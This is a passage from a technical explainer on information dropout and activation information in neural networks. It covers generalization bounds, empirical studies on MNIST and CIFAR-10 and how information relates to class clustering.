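For networks without noise, Achille and colleagues define the effective information in the activations z as the information z would still contain about the input x if the weights had their hypothetical noise. Under several approximations, this effective information falls when the Fisher information of the weights falls.

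Effective information excludes details that are present in z but that the network does not use. The last layer of a classifier often contains enough information to reconstruct the input image, so another program may be able to recover private details from z even when the effective information is low.

### Activation information and performance on new data

Activation information can be finite and still be a poor guide to how well a network performs. Vera and colleagues proved in 2021 that it limits the gap between training and test loss. The main term of their bound grows in proportion to √I(x; z) · ln N/√N for N training examples. This term also contains a factor that is at least the number of cells into which the proof divides the input space. With only ten cells, 5 nats of information, 5,000 examples and ten classes, the main term is at least 12.8 nats at 95 per cent confidence. Uniform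 guessing gives a loss of 2.30 nats, so the bound is too loose to be useful in this case.

They used the theorem as a guide to trends and tested it by training small networks on 5,000 images. With information dropout, the best accuracy was 93.3 per cent on MNIST and 44.6 per cent on CIFAR-10. As they increased the penalty, both the estimated information and the gap between training and test loss fell. A stronger penalty also changes the network in other ways, so this doesn't show that the drop in information narrowed the gap.

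An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Understanding the Behaviour of the Empirical Cross-Entropy Beyond the Training Distribution* (Vera, Piantanida and Rey Vega, 2019), applied a similar bound to altered test data. They trained networks on ordinary MNIST digits and tested them on digits rotated by up to 45 degrees and shifted by up to 5 pixels. They report that activation information followed the "testing gap", which is the difference between the loss on a small test sample and the expected loss on the same kind of altered data. This gap measures how unreliable a small test is, not how much worse the network performs on altered digits.

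In 2023, Adilova and colleagues got mixed results with information dropout. They trained Achille and Soatto's network on CIFAR-10 with one dropout layer and raised the limit on the noise from 0.7 to 0.95. (They call these values variances, although the original 0.7 was a standard deviation.) A larger β reduced I(x; z), as intended, but at β = 20 the test error was 5 per cent higher and the training error 10 per cent higher. In the full-size network, the information fell during training when β was small and hardly changed when β was large. In a network with a quarter of the filters and a small β, the information rose throughout training.

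In networks with Gaussian dropout, their estimates of I(x; z) fell during training, while binning estimates did not. I(x; z) was often orders of magnitude larger than the information about the label. They conclude that a link between compression and better performance on new data is questionable.

The 2026 study tested about 500 networks on five image and text datasets. One group used multiplicative Gaussian noise of fixed variance. The other used additive noise that depended on the input, with a penalty on the information that the representation z carries about the input x beyond what the label provides. For each trained network, the study measured either I(x; z) or this extra information, along with how tightly the representations of each class clustered.

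Among networks with additive noise, those with more information had tighter clusters, contrary to what one might expect. The rank correlation between information and cluster spread was −0.75 on training data and −0.83 on test data. Networks with more information also tended to be more accurate, because the strongest penalties caused underfitting. With multiplicative noise the correlation was weaker, at −0.46, and some training settings reversed its sign.

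In a simple model, activation information is low if the points of each class lie close together, but also if strong noise makes distant points hard to distinguish. Low activation information alone therefore does not show that a network has learned to ignore irrelevant differences between images.

They did not test multiplicative noise that adapts to the input, as information dropout's noise does. The main advantage of information dropout is a closed formula for the information, but that formula is specific to softplus units. With ReLUs or the activation functions common in Transformers, one would have to estimate the information numerically. *Rate-In* (2024) uses a related idea after training. It adjusts each layer's dropout rate according to how much information the noise removes, to improve estimates of the network's uncertainty.
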